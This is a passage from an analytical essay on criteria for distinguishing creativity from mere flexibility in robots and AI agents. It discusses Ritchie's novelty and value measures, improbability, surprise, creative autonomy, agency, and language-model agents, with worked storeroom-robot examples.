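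Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A²-VLA*, address the more modest problem of doing a known task with an unfamiliar tool. People first demonstrate the task by remote control with a few tools. A software agent then rebuilds the scenes in simulation and works out which part of each tool performs the task and how the robot must hold the tool. With a new tool, the agent looks for the corresponding part and tests its guess before the real robot moves. In one example, the robot had to lift a ring with a new hook. The first two parts of the hook that the agent chose missed the ring. It then tried a stretch that tilted forward, and the ring slid off. Finally it settled on a flat stretch near the tip, held nearly level.

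In simulation, the robot completed the task in 86.1% of trials with new tools when it followed movements transferred in this way. On three tasks with real robots, the method raised the success rate by 30.7 percentage points compared with the same robot policy alone. When the agent fails, it changes its description of the tool and tries again. The robot as a whole is being flexible, because the task and the skill stay the same throughout, though the change of description looks like restructuring on a small scale.

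Akbulut and colleagues, whose robots find substitutes for a missing tool, tested how much simulation adds to a language model. Their system gets its list of candidate features from GPT-5.2, and they also asked GPT-5.2 to pick the tools directly from a picture. The scores below are the share of suitable tools among a method's top *n* choices, where *n* is the number of suitable tools available.

| Task | Features tested in simulation | GPT-5.2 alone | Best other method | Full 3D models of all objects |
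|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling an object closer | 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Scooping sweets | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Stepping up to a high shelf | 66.7% | 0% | 66.7% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 supplied the suggestions in both cases, so the difference between the first two columns comes from the testing. The methods that relied on pictures often ranked crowbars highly, although crowbars, despite having the right shape for pulling, are too heavy for the robot's arm. Giving GPT-5.2 exact 3D models of the objects did not improve its choices. In the high-shelf task, a four-legged robot had to find something to stand on, and a vision model trained to recognise what objects are for did as well as the simulations.

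The system also has a simple response to an impasse. If the chosen tool fails, it first treats the failure as a sign that a relevant feature is missing, queries the language model for more features and runs the simulations again. If that doesn't help, it attributes the failure to differences between simulation and reality and tries the next tool. Such differences caused 2 errors in 24 cases, one with a soft toy shoe and one with a metal spoon. Querying the model again often helped, for instance when its first answer had left out a tool's mass. But the simulations can test only the features that the model lists, so any feature missing from its answers stays outside the robot's problem space.

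## Criteria that look at what the system produces

Some criteria for creativity start from a system's behaviour, whereas telling whether a robot has changed its problem space requires knowing what was in its program beforehand. Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, gives two reasons for judging programs by their behaviour. First, people routinely call a poem or an invention creative without knowing what went on in its maker's mind, and he wants the standard for programs to stay close to that practice. Second, he wants to avoid a circular argument, because if the definition of creativity already names a mechanism, nobody can find out by experiment whether that mechanism leads to creativity.

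### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie had in mind programs that write poems, jokes or stories. Human judges give each result two ratings between 0 and 1. Typicality is how clearly the result belongs to the intended kind, since many computer poems hardly count as poems. Value is how good it is. Ritchie avoids asking the judges how new or creative a result is, because they would compare it with everything they know, and he is interested in P-creativity, which concerns what is new to the program itself. His criteria instead assess novelty by whether a result is untypical and whether it is missing from the inspiring set *I*, the examples that guided the construction of the program.

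Suppose the storeroom robot has produced eight ways of getting boxes out of awkward places, and judges have rated them as follows.

| Behaviour | Typicality | Value | In *I*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the box by two sides and lift it | 1.0 | 0.9 | yes |
| Grip one edge and drag | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| Push the box out with the closed gripper | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| Grip a corner and twist the box free | 0.8 | 0.7 | no |
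| Scoop the box out with the tray | 0.2 | 0.9 | no |
| Hook the box with a coat hanger | 0.3 | 0.7 | no |
| Tip the shelf until everything slides off | 0.1 | 0.3 | no |
| Wave the arm above the gap | 0.1 | 0.0 | no |

Let *R* be the set of results (no longer Wiggins's rules), and let |*X*| be the number of members of a set *X*. *V*(*X*) contains the good members of *X*, here those with a value of at least 0.7, and *T*(*X*) contains the untypical ones, here those with a typicality of at most 0.3. Three of Ritchie's 18 criteria then give

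criterion 10a: 1 − |*I* ∩ *R*| / |*R*| = 1 − 3/8 ≈ 0.63

criterion 16: |*V*(*R* − *I*)| / |*R* − *I*| = 3/5 = 0.6

criterion 18: |*V*(*R* − *I*) ∩ *T*(*R* − *I*)| / |*R* − *I*| = 2/5 = 0.4

The first criterion is the share of results that do not copy the inspiring set. Waving the arm raises this share as much as scooping does. The second is the share of new results that are good. The third counts only new results that are both good and untypical, so only the tray and the coat hanger count.

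Ritchie originally wrote each criterion as a condition that a program meets if its score exceeds some threshold. The researchers who applied the criteria reported the scores instead, and he came to think this might be the better use. He also objects to treating the list as a checklist. Some criteria reward typical results and others reward untypical ones, so an assessor has to choose the criteria that fit the kind of creativity in question. He suggests that good, typical results might correspond to Boden's exploratory creativity and good, untypical ones to transformational creativity, although Boden defines both kinds by the process rather than the result.

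### What the scores depend on

If the judges' cut-off for a good result rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the coat hanger and the twisted corner no longer count as good, and criteria 16 and 18 both fall to 0.2. The choice of cut-off also affects results with real data. Pablo Gervás had volunteers rate 168 stanzas by his Spanish poetry generator. With a cut-off of 0.7, 24% of the stanzas were good, and with 0.3, 68% were. The share of good stanzas among the untypical ones ranged from 0 to 45%, depending on the cut-offs he used for quality and typicality. Ritchie suggests basing cut-offs on what people achieve. In a study of computer melodies, 8 of 21 exceeded the average rating that the same judges gave to melodies by human composers. For the storeroom, the judges could also rate attempts by people retrieving the box by remote control.

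The scores also depend on what counts as the same behaviour. A controller that corrects its steering on a wet floor follows a slightly different path each time. If the tester compares paths to the millimetre, every delivery is new, and a plain delivery robot scores 1 on criterion 10a. Ritchie considers the lack of a similarity measure an important weakness. He proposes replacing *I* with its neighbourhood, which is everything within a distance *d* of a member of *I*, so that near-copies no longer count as new, but this requires someone to choose *d*.

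The inspiring set may be hard to identify. For a hand-written planner, it might be the three behaviours that the engineers programmed. For the robots studied by Akbulut and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, it would include the training data of their vision-language models, which may well show people using trays to get things out of gaps. Because such a set is impossible to list, nobody can work out *R* − *I* with confidence.

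Ritchie describes a partial remedy that he developed with Simon Colton and Alison Pease. The tester removes a piece of knowledge from the program, records which good results disappear, and divides the number of lost results that belong to *I* by the number that do not. This ratio measures how far the knowledge was "fine-tuned" to reproduce known examples. Suppose engineers delete a file of object shapes, and the robot can no longer lift a box by two sides, drag it by an edge or scoop it with the tray. The first two behaviours are in *I* and the third is not, so the score is 2/1 = 2. A score above 1 means that the program needed the deleted knowledge for more old solutions than new ones.

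### Novelty and value for robots

A robot usually has a goal that a sensor can check, whereas a poem has no agreed measure of success. *RoboWits* (2026), a set of test tasks for a two-armed robot at a table, scores every attempt both as a success or failure and on a continuous scale of progress. The instructions give only the goal, such as pinching a bank card, and not the possible step of pushing the card to the table's edge first. Such scores can stand in for the judges' value ratings. Ritchie is not sure that his criteria suit cases where a program can recognise complete success by itself. He made a similar remark about the program Divago, whose developers measured value by fit to a stated goal and typicality by closeness to the inspiring set, which merged two kinds of novelty he had kept separate.

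Doncieux defines creativity for robotics and applies the definition to learning and developmental processes. He calls for criteria based on creativity to compare how well different approaches prepare robots for new situations, whether through robustness or adaptation. These criteria would then also measure robustness and flexibility, so a high score would not be meant to distinguish a creative robot from a flexible one.

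*DREAM Architecture* (2020), a later robot-learning paper co-written by Doncieux, defines open-ended learning as the ability to "continuously generate novel and adapted behaviors". Adapted behaviours are those that fulfil a goal, and the paper equates the combination of novelty and adaptation with creativity. The word "continuously" adds a requirement that is missing from Ritchie's ratios. A robot that discovered scooping and then nothing else could keep its score on criterion 18 for ever, but it would not be an open-ended learner.

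### Improbability instead of value

Dorin and Korb (2009), in *Improbable Creativity*, drop value from the definition. Their central notion is a framework, a procedure with some randomness in it that generates things of a certain kind. Cubism is a framework for paintings, and a robot's planner is one for movements. Creativity is the introduction and use of a framework that makes likely what earlier frameworks made unlikely or impossible. For a given result *x*, the comparison is

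*P*(*x* under the new framework) / *P*(*x* under the old framework)

If the robot would have tried scooping in 1 of 10,000 attempts under the old framework and now does so in half of its attempts, the ratio is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. The less likely the old framework was to produce the result, the more creative the new one is.

Dorin and Korb argue against requiring value mainly because it depends on how people receive a work, which happens after the creative activity and sometimes after the creator's death. Critics systematically undervalued the work of women in art and science, and it would be perverse to conclude that the work was less creative. Dorin and Korb also reject the requirement that a result be appropriate to its genre. When Duchamp exhibited a urinal, one could doubt that it was visual art without doubting that it was creative. Anyone who needs a narrower concept can still speak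 of "valued creativity". By their definition, tipping over the shelf could be as creative as scooping with the tray.

 

The definition is useful for testing neural networks, because a tester can estimate these probabilities without a list of the network's actions. Suppose the tester runs the old policy 10,000 times in simulation and it never scoops. The probability of scooping is then below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the new policy scoops half the time, the ratio is at least about 1,700. The tester must decide how finely to describe the results, because any exact path through space has a probability of zero under every framework. Dorin and Korb accept this and tie their definition to the precision at which people normally measure things.

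As Dorin and Korb point out, applying the criterion to a single product also requires knowing the procedure behind it and the alternatives. Still, a product that would be very improbable under every known procedure is evidence that the system used a new one.

### Surprise

Boden and others list surprise as a further condition for creativity. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, describe a test that gives surprise a definite role, though they use it to diagnose emergence, the appearance of behaviour that escapes or exceeds the designer's intent. They developed it with Mathieu Capcarrère, and it has three conditions:

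1. **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, such as sensor readings and motor commands.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in another language, such as "it avoids obstacles".
3. **Surprise.** The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to this observer.

Two imaginary robots illustrate the criterion. A mail cart follows lines painted on an office floor, and the engineer who lays the lines knows where it will go, so the cart fails the third condition. A cleaning robot, whose controller comes from simulated evolution, picks up 72% of the rubbish it finds. Its designer cannot fully explain its strange paths in terms of sensors and motors, so the robot passes.

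The test requires an observer who knows the design, so the amazement of a visitor who has never seen a mail cart does not count. But two engineers who know the same design may still differ in how much they can explain, and Ronald and Sipper expect surprise to fade as people gain experience with a technique. A robot could therefore lose the label without changing. Ronald and Sipper ask how lasting the surprise is, meaning how hard the observer has to work to close the gap between the design and the observed behavior.

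Some technologies also meet the surprise criterion easily. Ronald and Sipper count neural networks that recognise handwriting as surprising, because nobody can fully explain how the networks classify characters they have not seen before. Most robot policies trained today would pass by that standard, and so would their unexpected failures, since the test does not consider whether the behaviour is any good.

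### The verdict of observers

In 2012, Simon Colton and Geraint Wiggins defined computational creativity as the study and engineering of systems which, by taking on particular responsibilities, "exhibit behaviours that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". Under this definition, the observers decide how to weigh novelty, value and surprise. This suggests testing a system by showing people its behaviour and asking whether they consider it creative.

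Deciding what to show them is difficult. In *What is Creativity?*, Hertzmann imagines an employee who knows no Spanish but writes a Spanish poem by following detailed rules, some of which involve rolling dice. Readers admire the poem as original, but Hertzmann thinks most people would not call the employee creative once they knew about the rules. He adds that if ratings of the output were enough, we would have had creative machines for decades, including Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON and the few lines of code that generate the endless, unpredictable images of the Mandelbrot set.

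Colton himself argues that assessors should consider how a program produces its results as well as the results themselves. On that view, the observers have to see the robot at work and know something about its program. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) likewise requires a machine to represent its environment and not merely turn inputs into outputs.

Observers can also be persuaded. Colton holds that people must perceive skill, appreciation and imagination in a system. Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, infers from this that a program could improve its standing by promoting itself. The requirement that observers be "unbiased" is meant to exclude such influences, but it includes no method for finding observers who have no opinion about whether machines can be creative.

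### Three systems that should fail

A useful criterion should reject systems that are merely robust, merely flexible or merely random. Suppose a tester examines one of each:

- The robust controller has one programmed way of gripping and carrying a box. It delivers on wet and dry floors, and the tester treats small differences in its path as the same behaviour.
- The flexible robot has 20 ways of handling objects. Engineers programmed 12 of them, and the robot learned the other 8 by adjusting those 12 to new objects. All 20 work, and none is untypical.
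- The random generator produces 1,000 different sequences of arm movements. Two of them happen to free a box in an untypical way, and the other 998 achieve nothing.

The last column of the table shows the random generator with a filter added. A sensor checks whether the box has reached the bench undamaged, and the generator presents only the two sequences that passed. A dash means that a system has no new results to assess.

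| Criterion | Robust controller | Flexible robot | Random generator | Random generator with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not copied (10a) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| New and good (16) | – | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| New, good and untypical (18) | – | 0 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Improbable before | no | yes, for 8 behaviours | yes, at first | yes |
| Emergence test | no | depends on its design | no | unclear |
| Observers' verdict | probably no | possibly | probably no | probably yes |

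The entries for the observers are guesses, and they assume that the observers see only the behaviour.

The flexible robot wrongly passes criterion 16, because adjusting a grasp to a new object produces new and good behaviour. It fails criterion 18, but only because the judges found its behaviour typical. If one of the eight learned grasps had looked odd to them, that grasp would have counted, however routine the adjustment was. An ingenious solution that looked ordinary would also fail criterion 18.

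Dorin and Korb's definition excludes the robust controller because the controller introduces no new framework when it runs, although its engineers may have introduced one when they designed it. The flexible robot qualifies through ordinary learning. If practice raises the probability of a certain grasp from 1% to 90%, the ratio is 90, which is far below the 5,000 for scooping, but the definition sets no minimum.

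The random generator is a harder case for Dorin and Korb. Before it was installed, the robot almost never waved its arm aimlessly, and now it does little else, so the new framework makes likely what used to be improbable. Dorin and Korb discuss a text generator called Racter, which combined templates with random words and soon bored its readers. They reply that such randomness has a narrow scope and that its novelty runs out quickly. This explains why the second hour of arm-waving is not creative, but it does not rule out calling the first few minutes creative.

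Whether the first two systems pass the emergence test depends on how their engineers built them. A conventional feedback controller fails, but an equally robust one trained as a neural network would probably pass, which shows that the test detects something other than creativity. The random generator fails because someone who knows the program expects aimless movement and sees it. The result for the version with the filter is unclear, because that version works like a crude form of the simulated evolution that Ronald and Sipper find surprising.

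### Does value keep the random generator out?

The value requirement by itself rules out the unfiltered random generator, which scored 0.002 on criteria 16 and 18, but not the filtered one. The filter raises both scores to 1 without changing how the generator finds anything. The robot that thought of the tray scored only 0.6 and 0.4, because its failures counted against it.

Ventura makes the same point with an imaginary program called RASTER. It fills a grid of 450 × 350 pixels with black and white at random, compares the result with a randomly chosen picture from the web, and presents it only if the two are nearly identical. There are 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰ such grids, so we have to imagine the program running for unlimited time. Everything it presents is a recognisable picture. Only three of Ritchie's criteria apply, because RASTER has no inspiring set and typicality and value are the same here. RASTER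 passes all three, but Ventura concludes that it is definitely not creative.

RASTER is a flawed counterexample because its output nearly duplicates pictures that already exist. It counts as new only because the inspiring set is empty. Ventura notes that one could also require the output to be a minimum distance from the web picture. The storeroom generator avoids this problem because its sensor checks for a delivered box and does not compare the movements with any known solution.

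Ritchie never claimed that his criteria exclude random generation. He suggests using it as a baseline, so that a tester can check statistically whether a program's ratings differ from those of a random search. The comparison works only if both systems present their results under the same rules, because a program that filters its output would easily outscore a baseline that doesn't.

A test could instead give the system credit for its filter. Boden regards recognising the worth of one's own ideas as part of creativity, and Ritchie proposes comparing a program's ratings of its own results with those of outside judges. The storeroom generator would do well on this comparison, since its sensor nearly always detects correctly whether the box has arrived. But its designers chose the sensor and what it checks, so they deserve most of the credit for that judgement.

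Ventura suggests measuring efficiency as well. If *D* is the set of discarded attempts, the score is

|*R*| / |*D* ∪ *R*|

The filtered generator scores 2/1,000 = 0.002. The measure separates it from a robot that tries three things and then reaches for the tray, but it also gives low scores to systems with a better claim to creativity. The six-legged robot of Cully and colleagues kept about 13,000 gaits from 40 million rounds of simulation, so it scores roughly 0.0003, lower than the filtered generator. A reviewer of Ventura's paper proposed requiring results that took longer to find to be more valuable. Both approaches require a record of the discarded attempts, which the finished behaviour does not contain.

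## Criteria that look at how the system works

The random generator with its filter and the robot that thinks of the tray may free a box by exactly the same movement. Anyone who wants to call only the robot creative has to consider how each arrived at that movement. Colin and colleagues think an assessor should look at the process in any case. On the usual view, a product is creative if it is novel and valuable, and a process is creative if it leads to such products. Colin and colleagues hold instead that some processes are creative in themselves, and that a product is creative if it comes from the successful use of one of them.

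Under these criteria, an assessor can check whether the system copied a result instead of estimating how new it is. The assessor can also find out what the system made the result for and how well it serves that purpose, instead of asking how valuable it is in general. A lucky result, such as a good sonnet typed by a monkey, does not count as creative, even if nobody can tell it from a deliberate one. Neither does a result that a computer finds by quickly trying every possibility, although we might call a person creative for producing the same thing.

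Colin and colleagues use the framework of Wiggins and Ritchie to define which processes are creative. A process qualifies if it can be accurately described as a search within a problem space combined with a search among problem spaces, without help from a programmer. Brute force can meet this definition, because a robot that tried every possible list of actions, and every plan that each list allows, would be searching at both levels without help. Colin and colleagues reject such a search on a separate intuition, that a creative search should look only at the most promising states. They also point out that a systematic search of a very large problem space could last a robot's whole life without finding anything good enough.

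Their exclusion of chance also needs a limit, because they regard biological evolution as a natural example of creativity, and evolution depends on random mutations. Presumably they exclude the monkey because it doesn't build on its lucky results. This is a reason to treat the filtered generator differently from the algorithm that found gaits for the six-legged robot. The generator's thousandth attempt is as random as its first, while the gait algorithm makes new gaits by changing the best ones it has stored. The efficiency score in the previous section, however, ranked the generator above the gait algorithm.

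### A celebrated move found by search

The ban on exhaustive computation is easy to apply to a toy robot but harder to apply to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In a game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was one no human opponent would have played. Lee said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities until this move convinced him it was creative.

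Helliwell's *Can AI Create with flair?* compares AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gaut called Deep Blue "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess", because it surveyed vastly more positions than a person could and picked the best. AlphaGo also searches, but one neural network selects promising moves, another evaluates positions, and the program simulates games to find the move most likely to win. It cannot go through all possible games, since the first four moves on an empty board alone allow about 16.7 billion sequences (361 × 360 × 359 × 358). If the first network selected only ten moves per turn, there would be 10,000.

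Helliwell doubts that one can dismiss AlphaGo as a mechanical searcher, though she does not want to rest the case for machine creativity on one move. Her doubt seems right, because a search can be enormous and still very selective, and AlphaGo learned how to select. By Colin and colleagues' test, AlphaGo's search therefore differs from the brute force they reject. However, AlphaGo chose the move from the legal moves it could always consider, so the move shows exploratory creativity at best. A spectator who saw only the board could not have distinguished AlphaGo from a machine that had worked through every possible game, although no such machine could exist.

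A criterion that rules out chance and brute force still admits flexible systems. For example, a robot can adjust a known grasp to fit a ball without guessing at random or trying every option.

### Creative autonomy

A sceptic can always say that a creative program only extends the creativity of its programmer. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, responds to this complaint by describing what he calls creative autonomy. A system has it if it meets three conditions:

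- **Autonomous evaluation.** The system can judge a result without consulting anyone while it forms the judgement. It may have learned its standards from others, or a programmer may have supplied them.
- **Autonomous change.** The system starts and guides changes to its own standards. Outside events may prompt a change, but nobody tells the system when to change or whether the new standards are acceptable. It also must not simply apply a fixed conversion to someone else's standards.
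- **Non-randomness.** Neither the judgements nor the changes are purely random, though the system may try out random variations of a standard.

Suppose the owner of a flexible robot has fixed its goal, which is to get every box to the bench quickly and undamaged. The robot meets the first condition because it judges its deliveries with its own clock and sensor, without asking anyone. Its judgements are also not random. But it fails the second condition because it will always judge deliveries by speed and damage, however many new grasps it learns.

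The robot that invents scooping with the tray also fails this condition, because it has changed its list of actions but still judges the result by the owner's standard. Another robot could come to prefer quiet deliveries and start using the quietest of its stored grasps. It would have changed its standards without doing anything it could not do before. Autonomous change therefore concerns a system's ends, while a change in the problem space usually concerns its means. This does not contradict Jennings, who claims only that creative autonomy gives a system the potential for creative results. He believes that greater creativity lies in which problems one chooses rather than in how one solves them.

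He also sketches how a system could acquire standards of its own. It starts by combining the standards of several critics, giving more weight to those it likes, and it remembers past successes with something like pride. Suppose the robot rates its work by a weighted average of two supervisors' opinions. Supervisor A gives the tray rescue 0.9 and supervisor B gives it 0.4. With weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the robot rates the rescue at 0.75 and stores it as a success. Later it comes to trust B more, the weights swap, and the rating falls to 0.55. If the program does not allow such a large drop in the value of its past successes, it has to add a standard that neither supervisor supplied, such as a preference for solutions that use what is already in the room.

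With a single critic, this would not amount to autonomy, because the critic could keep provoking changes until the system's standards suited him. Jennings expects that with many critics, who influence one another as well as the system, any single critic would find such control much harder. He also expects that nobody could then say which creator was leading a change in standards, though he calls this a strong claim that still needs empirical work. However, the programmer also chose the rule about pride, so a determined sceptic could say that the programmer's creativity now lies in the rule for changing standards.

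### Does a creator have to intend the result?

A system could choose its own standards without intending anything in the way a person does, and philosophers disagree about whether this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether a creative process must express the creator's agency. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* (Helliwell, 2024) explains how this question applies to machines. On some accounts, creativity requires agency. Philosophers typically understand agency as a capacity for intentional action, which they take to require mental states. On these accounts, then, machines cannot be creative if they have no mental states.

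Gaut also uses examples to defend the requirement of agency. Someone who knocks over paint in a studio by accident has not been creative, even if the paint forms a beautiful and original picture on a canvas. Helliwell reports that Gaut also excludes a person who tries every available combination, a person who paints by numbers, and a chimpanzee that keeps adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away. To rule out all four, Gaut requires what he calls flair, which means that the maker has a relevant purpose, some skill or understanding, some judgement in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the work.

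Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, also argue that nothing is creative without the right kind of process. They point out that when people are asked why they call something creative, they usually refer to how somebody made it, and that "this sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense. Calling someone creative is also a form of praise, and it makes little sense to praise a person for something they were not responsible for. Together with the spilled paint example, these observations make a good case that creativity requires more than new and valuable results.

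Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, agree that the person who spills the paint is not creative, but their reason is that the spill gives no evidence of an ability to do anything like it again. On their account, calling a system creative means inferring that its internal organisation enables it to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, in a goal-directed way. Repeated success is one of the best signs of such an ability. Intention is another, because a person who announces a plan and then carries it out has probably not just been lucky. Other signs are that the system adapts to obstacles, can explain its work afterwards, or was designed for this purpose. None of these signs is necessary.

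This account explains why intentions seem so important without making them a requirement. It also covers creators who succeed only once. Emily Brontë wrote a single novel, but *Wuthering Heights* contains many smaller creative achievements and we know she planned it carefully, so we can infer that she could have written another.

Pearson and colleagues also appeal to how people use the word. The phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in English-language books since about 2017, and in news articles too. They treat this as only suggestive, since some writers may use the phrase to deny that AI is creative. It can also mean AI for creative work, much as "creative software" does. In a survey they cite, people rated artificial agents lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to go together, which gives defenders of agency some support.

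The most serious problem with inferring ability from results is that a system can produce consistent results without having the ability. Pearson and colleagues say that if a black box kept producing masterpieces, we would call it creative because of its consistency. But suppose the box contains 500 unpublished poems by a dead poet and releases one a week. It would impress readers for more than nine years, and they would stop calling it creative as soon as someone opened it. Pearson and colleagues can accept this, because they regard the inference as fallible. Consistency is then only evidence about the process inside the box, and that process determines whether the box is creative.

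Consistency is also ambiguous for a robot. Repeating one rescue shows only reliability, so the robot would need to keep finding new solutions to different problems. But a flexible robot also does this when it adjusts its grasp to one unfamiliar object after another. Each adjustment is new to the robot, useful and not random, and the robot responds to obstacles. These signs all indicate an ability, but it could be flexibility rather than creativity.

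The two sides are closer than they first appear. Helliwell notes that Gaut's rule against accidents requires a relevant purpose but does not mention intention. Pearson and colleagues require goal-directedness. A robot that slides the tray under the box because its planner is searching for a way to free the box meets both requirements, at least in a thin sense, while one that knocks the tray there by accident meets neither. The two sides still disagree about whether the agent must consciously represent and want its goal. The answer matters a great deal for whether today's machines can be creative at all, but it does not help distinguish creativity from flexibility, since a person who changes grip to pick up a ball acts as intentionally as one who reaches for a tray.

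### A system with goals of its own

Another criterion is whose purpose a system serves. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, imagine questioning The Painting Fool, a program that paints portraits, and getting only truthful answers. It painted a portrait the way it did because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to, in order to give it an interesting backstory that would make it seem more creative. Asking the same questions about the storeroom robot would soon lead to an owner who wants boxes moved.

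Guckelsberger and colleagues find goals that belong to the system itself in living things. A living cell has to keep producing and repairing itself or it stops existing, so a change can be good or bad for the cell regardless of what anyone else wants. Following earlier work by Froese and Ziemke, they give two conditions for an agent to have its own goals. It must generate and maintain its own identity, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay away from the limits of what it can survive.

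Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that any such agent in a changing environment must show "adaptive creativity", which means responding flexibly, in new and valuable ways, to disturbances it may never have met. The flatworms that regrew their heads in barium fit this description well. A delivery robot that drives to its charger when the battery runs low also avoids a limit, but it does not fit, because it does not produce or maintain its own body and its designers decided that an empty battery was bad. Guckelsberger and colleagues have similar doubts about a group of small robots that make up tunes and listen to one another's. The robots seek tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange, but it is unclear what such tunes have to do with their survival.

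This proposal makes it unusually clear whose goals count, but it has consequences that many people will not accept. Under it, every organism that adapts is creative, while a program with nothing to lose has no creative agency of its own, however ingenious its inventions. Guckelsberger and colleagues welcome the first consequence and suggest that people overlook much creativity in nature because other organisms' bodies and needs differ so much from ours.

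Much flexible behaviour also counts as adaptive creativity. Guckelsberger and colleagues count behaviour as novel if the system responds in a different way to a familiar disturbance, or responds in any way to a new one. When the six-legged robot first lost a leg, its response would have been novel in the second sense, even though it used a stored gait. The robot does not meet the other condition for adaptive creativity, because walking fast is its designers' goal, not its own. An animal that escaped a new predator by using an old trick would meet both conditions.

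### Ten requirements for a creative machine

*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* lists ten requirements, which include neither consciousness nor a struggle for survival. The machine must represent its environment, perceive a limited but adjustable part of it, identify what is wrong there, intervene, observe the consequences and update its knowledge. It must also be able to change the limits of what it considers, build larger structures through local steps, take ethical and social values into account, and support a shared life with people.

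When the six-legged robot recovers from an injury, it does much of what the first six requirements describe. These requirements exclude a machine that produces outputs but receives no information about what happens to them. They do not exclude a flexible machine.

The seventh requirement, "rescoping", is more useful here. The paper describes it as the main structural difference between creativity and routine optimisation, because a system without it keeps working within the same frame. A robot would rescope if it stopped trying to free the fallen box and started investigating the gap that boxes keep falling into. The paper separates creativity from autonomy on similar grounds, since a system may follow goals, use tools and improve its performance without help, yet never change the conditions under which it acts.

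Rescoping resembles a change in the problem space but is less exactly defined, and the paper leaves formalising and measuring it to future work. Rescoping therefore faces the same objection about levels of description. If an engineer has written a rule that makes the robot examine the whole room after ten failures, one observer will say that the robot has changed its frame, and another that it has carried out the next step of its program.

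The last two requirements raise a different problem because they make creativity depend partly on being good. Pearson and colleagues observe that people readily call the design of torture devices creative. A robot that invented ingenious shortcuts and ignored the safety of the people around it would be unsuitable for a storeroom, but its shortcuts would still be inventive.

### What language-model agents lack

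*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, April 2026) sorts these disagreements into two senses of creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on whether a result is observably new, valuable and surprising. Ontological creativity depends on how the result came about, including the process, the creator's relation to the surrounding culture, and whether the creator is a person with intentions. The paper concludes that language-model agents show functionalist creativity, though not in its highest form, and lack important parts of the ontological kind.

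Such an agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. In each round, the model writes its reasoning and an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. Franceschelli and Musolesi look for creativity in both the individual steps and the final result, since either can be creative without the other. For example, a chef may invent a new way of cutting carrots that doesn't change the stew.

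Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that these agents produce new, valuable and surprising results by combining ideas and exploring known spaces. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions and proposing a general rule. A different version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. They still deny that agents achieve transformational creativity. They distinguish interpolation (looking between known examples) and extrapolation (looking beyond them) from "hyperpolation", which adds or changes the dimensions used to describe the examples. If a robot has learned to find boxes at various points on the floor, finding one at an unfamiliar point between them requires interpolation, and finding one farther out requires extrapolation. If the robot has described positions by only two coordinates, finding a box on a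 high shelf requires hyperpolation, because the robot has to add height.

They reach the negative verdict because a language model generates text by sampling from a probability distribution learned from human writing. Even if an agent writes its own tools, the tools come from that distribution, so in their view the agent fills gaps in the existing space and does not transform it.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns, and they describe this general kind of training, with rewards for correctness or human approval, as common. One would need experiments to find out whether it has pushed a given model far enough. Moreover, a low probability rules out an idea only if the sampling method discards unlikely words, and the loop can raise that probability. Suppose an idea takes five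 words, each of which the model would choose with a probability of 0.01. The model would then write the idea about once in 10 billion attempts. If notes from earlier failures raise each probability to 0.3, the idea appears about once in 410 attempts, although the model itself has not changed.

On the ontological side, Franceschelli and Musolesi credit agents with two advances over plain language models. Agents can evaluate and revise their work before returning it, and they can respond to their surroundings and to other agents. Three gaps remain. Agents work on tasks that come from outside and have no interest of their own in them. The language model usually retains nothing from a task after it ends. And agents do not act intentionally, which Franceschelli and Musolesi connect with a lack of consciousness. The second gap depends partly on what counts as part of the system. If an agent keeps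 the tools it has written, the agent as a whole has changed even though its language model has not.

They also call testing for transformational creativity an open and "potentially unsolvable" problem. One existing method trains a system on examples with a certain number of dimensions and then tests it in a space with one more dimension. But someone has to design the larger space for each application, which is itself a highly creative task. They expect that people will instead recognise transformational creativity when agents begin to produce results such as a new programming paradigm or a new kind of geometry.

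This pessimism is justified for general-purpose models, because nobody can list their starting space. It goes too far for a small planning domain like Cup World, where a tester can write down what the agent knows and what its world allows, then construct a problem that requires an addition.

Franceschelli and Musolesi had no general test, so they had to base their verdict on how the models work. This also limits how later results can count for or against it. A proof of an open mathematical problem would not refute their verdict, because they already accept that models can prove new theorems from established premises. An agent that introduced a fruitful new premise would be a counterexample, though other researchers might take years to recognise it as one. They expect that many of the present limits could disappear in the coming years.

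### Conditions that a flexible system can meet

A condition separates creativity from flexibility only if a system cannot meet it by applying or adjusting what it already has. Several of the conditions above exclude only mechanism, which in the table means replaying stored results, guessing blindly or trying everything. For each condition, the middle column gives a flexible system that meets it, if there is one.

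| Condition | Flexible system that meets it | Separates creativity from |
|---|---|---|
| No copying, pure chance or exhaustive search | A robot that adjusts a known grasp to a ball | Mechanism only |
| Evaluating one's own results | A delivery robot with a sensor at the bench | Mechanism only, and not from a random generator with a filter |
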